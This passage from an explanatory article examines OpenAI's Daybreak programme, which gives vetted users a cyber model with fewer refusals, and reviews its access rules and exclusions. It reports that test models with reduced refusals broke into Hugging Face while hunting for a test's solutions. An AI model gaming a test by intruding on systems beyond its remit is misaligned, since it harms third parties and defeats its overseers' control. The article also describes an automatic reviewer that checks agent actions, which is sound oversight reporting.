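In one published example, models were asked for a tool that bypasses the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief and a security tester could both use this tool, so the protection against misuse comes from restricting access to the model.

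These are OpenAI's own figures, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* could not verify them. They measure willingness to help, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often approved users misuse the models or how many honest applicants the company rejects. The test leaves out most of the routine work Blue is for, so the 2.0% doesn't show that Blue is nearly useless.

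Approval lifts restrictions more consistently than it gives users a more capable model. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing useful reports about them. OpenAI has used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that together could have let an attacker bypass one of its protections. OpenAI reported them to Google, which has fixed at least one.

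Besides the verification programme described earlier, Anthropic has a restricted cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils Daybreak, an AI-Powered Cybersecurity Project for Enterprise Software Defense*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI first released Sol in June, to only 20 government-approved partners.

### Who is shut out

OpenAI has written that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as CyberScoop reported in May, but its programme still has to accept or reject each applicant. According to OpenAI's help page, by November 2026 individuals needed a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check. The programme isn't open to anyone under 18 or available in every region. Support staff can't overturn or explain a failed check. OpenAI also removed some approved users from Blue because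 of its own technical error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

Organisations go through a separate process, and those without access can hire an approved security company. The company keeps control of the model, so its customers depend on what it offers and charges. In September OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which includes $1 billion in subsidised access, training and partnerships. The programme gives priority to defenders with few resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). It helps a small hospital that can't afford the service, but not a volunteer maintainer in an excluded region.

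An approved tester can later become dishonest and misuse the answers they get. Someone could also steal a tester's access, which is presumably one reason for the security keys.

Vetting the user also doesn't control what an agent does on its own. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* recounts that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, with reduced refusals for hacking tasks. They were looking for the solutions to a test, and no dishonest customer was involved. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing a model's safeguards also increases this kind of risk. It now urges Daybreak customers who use its coding agent to turn on an automatic reviewer, which checks each action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out.
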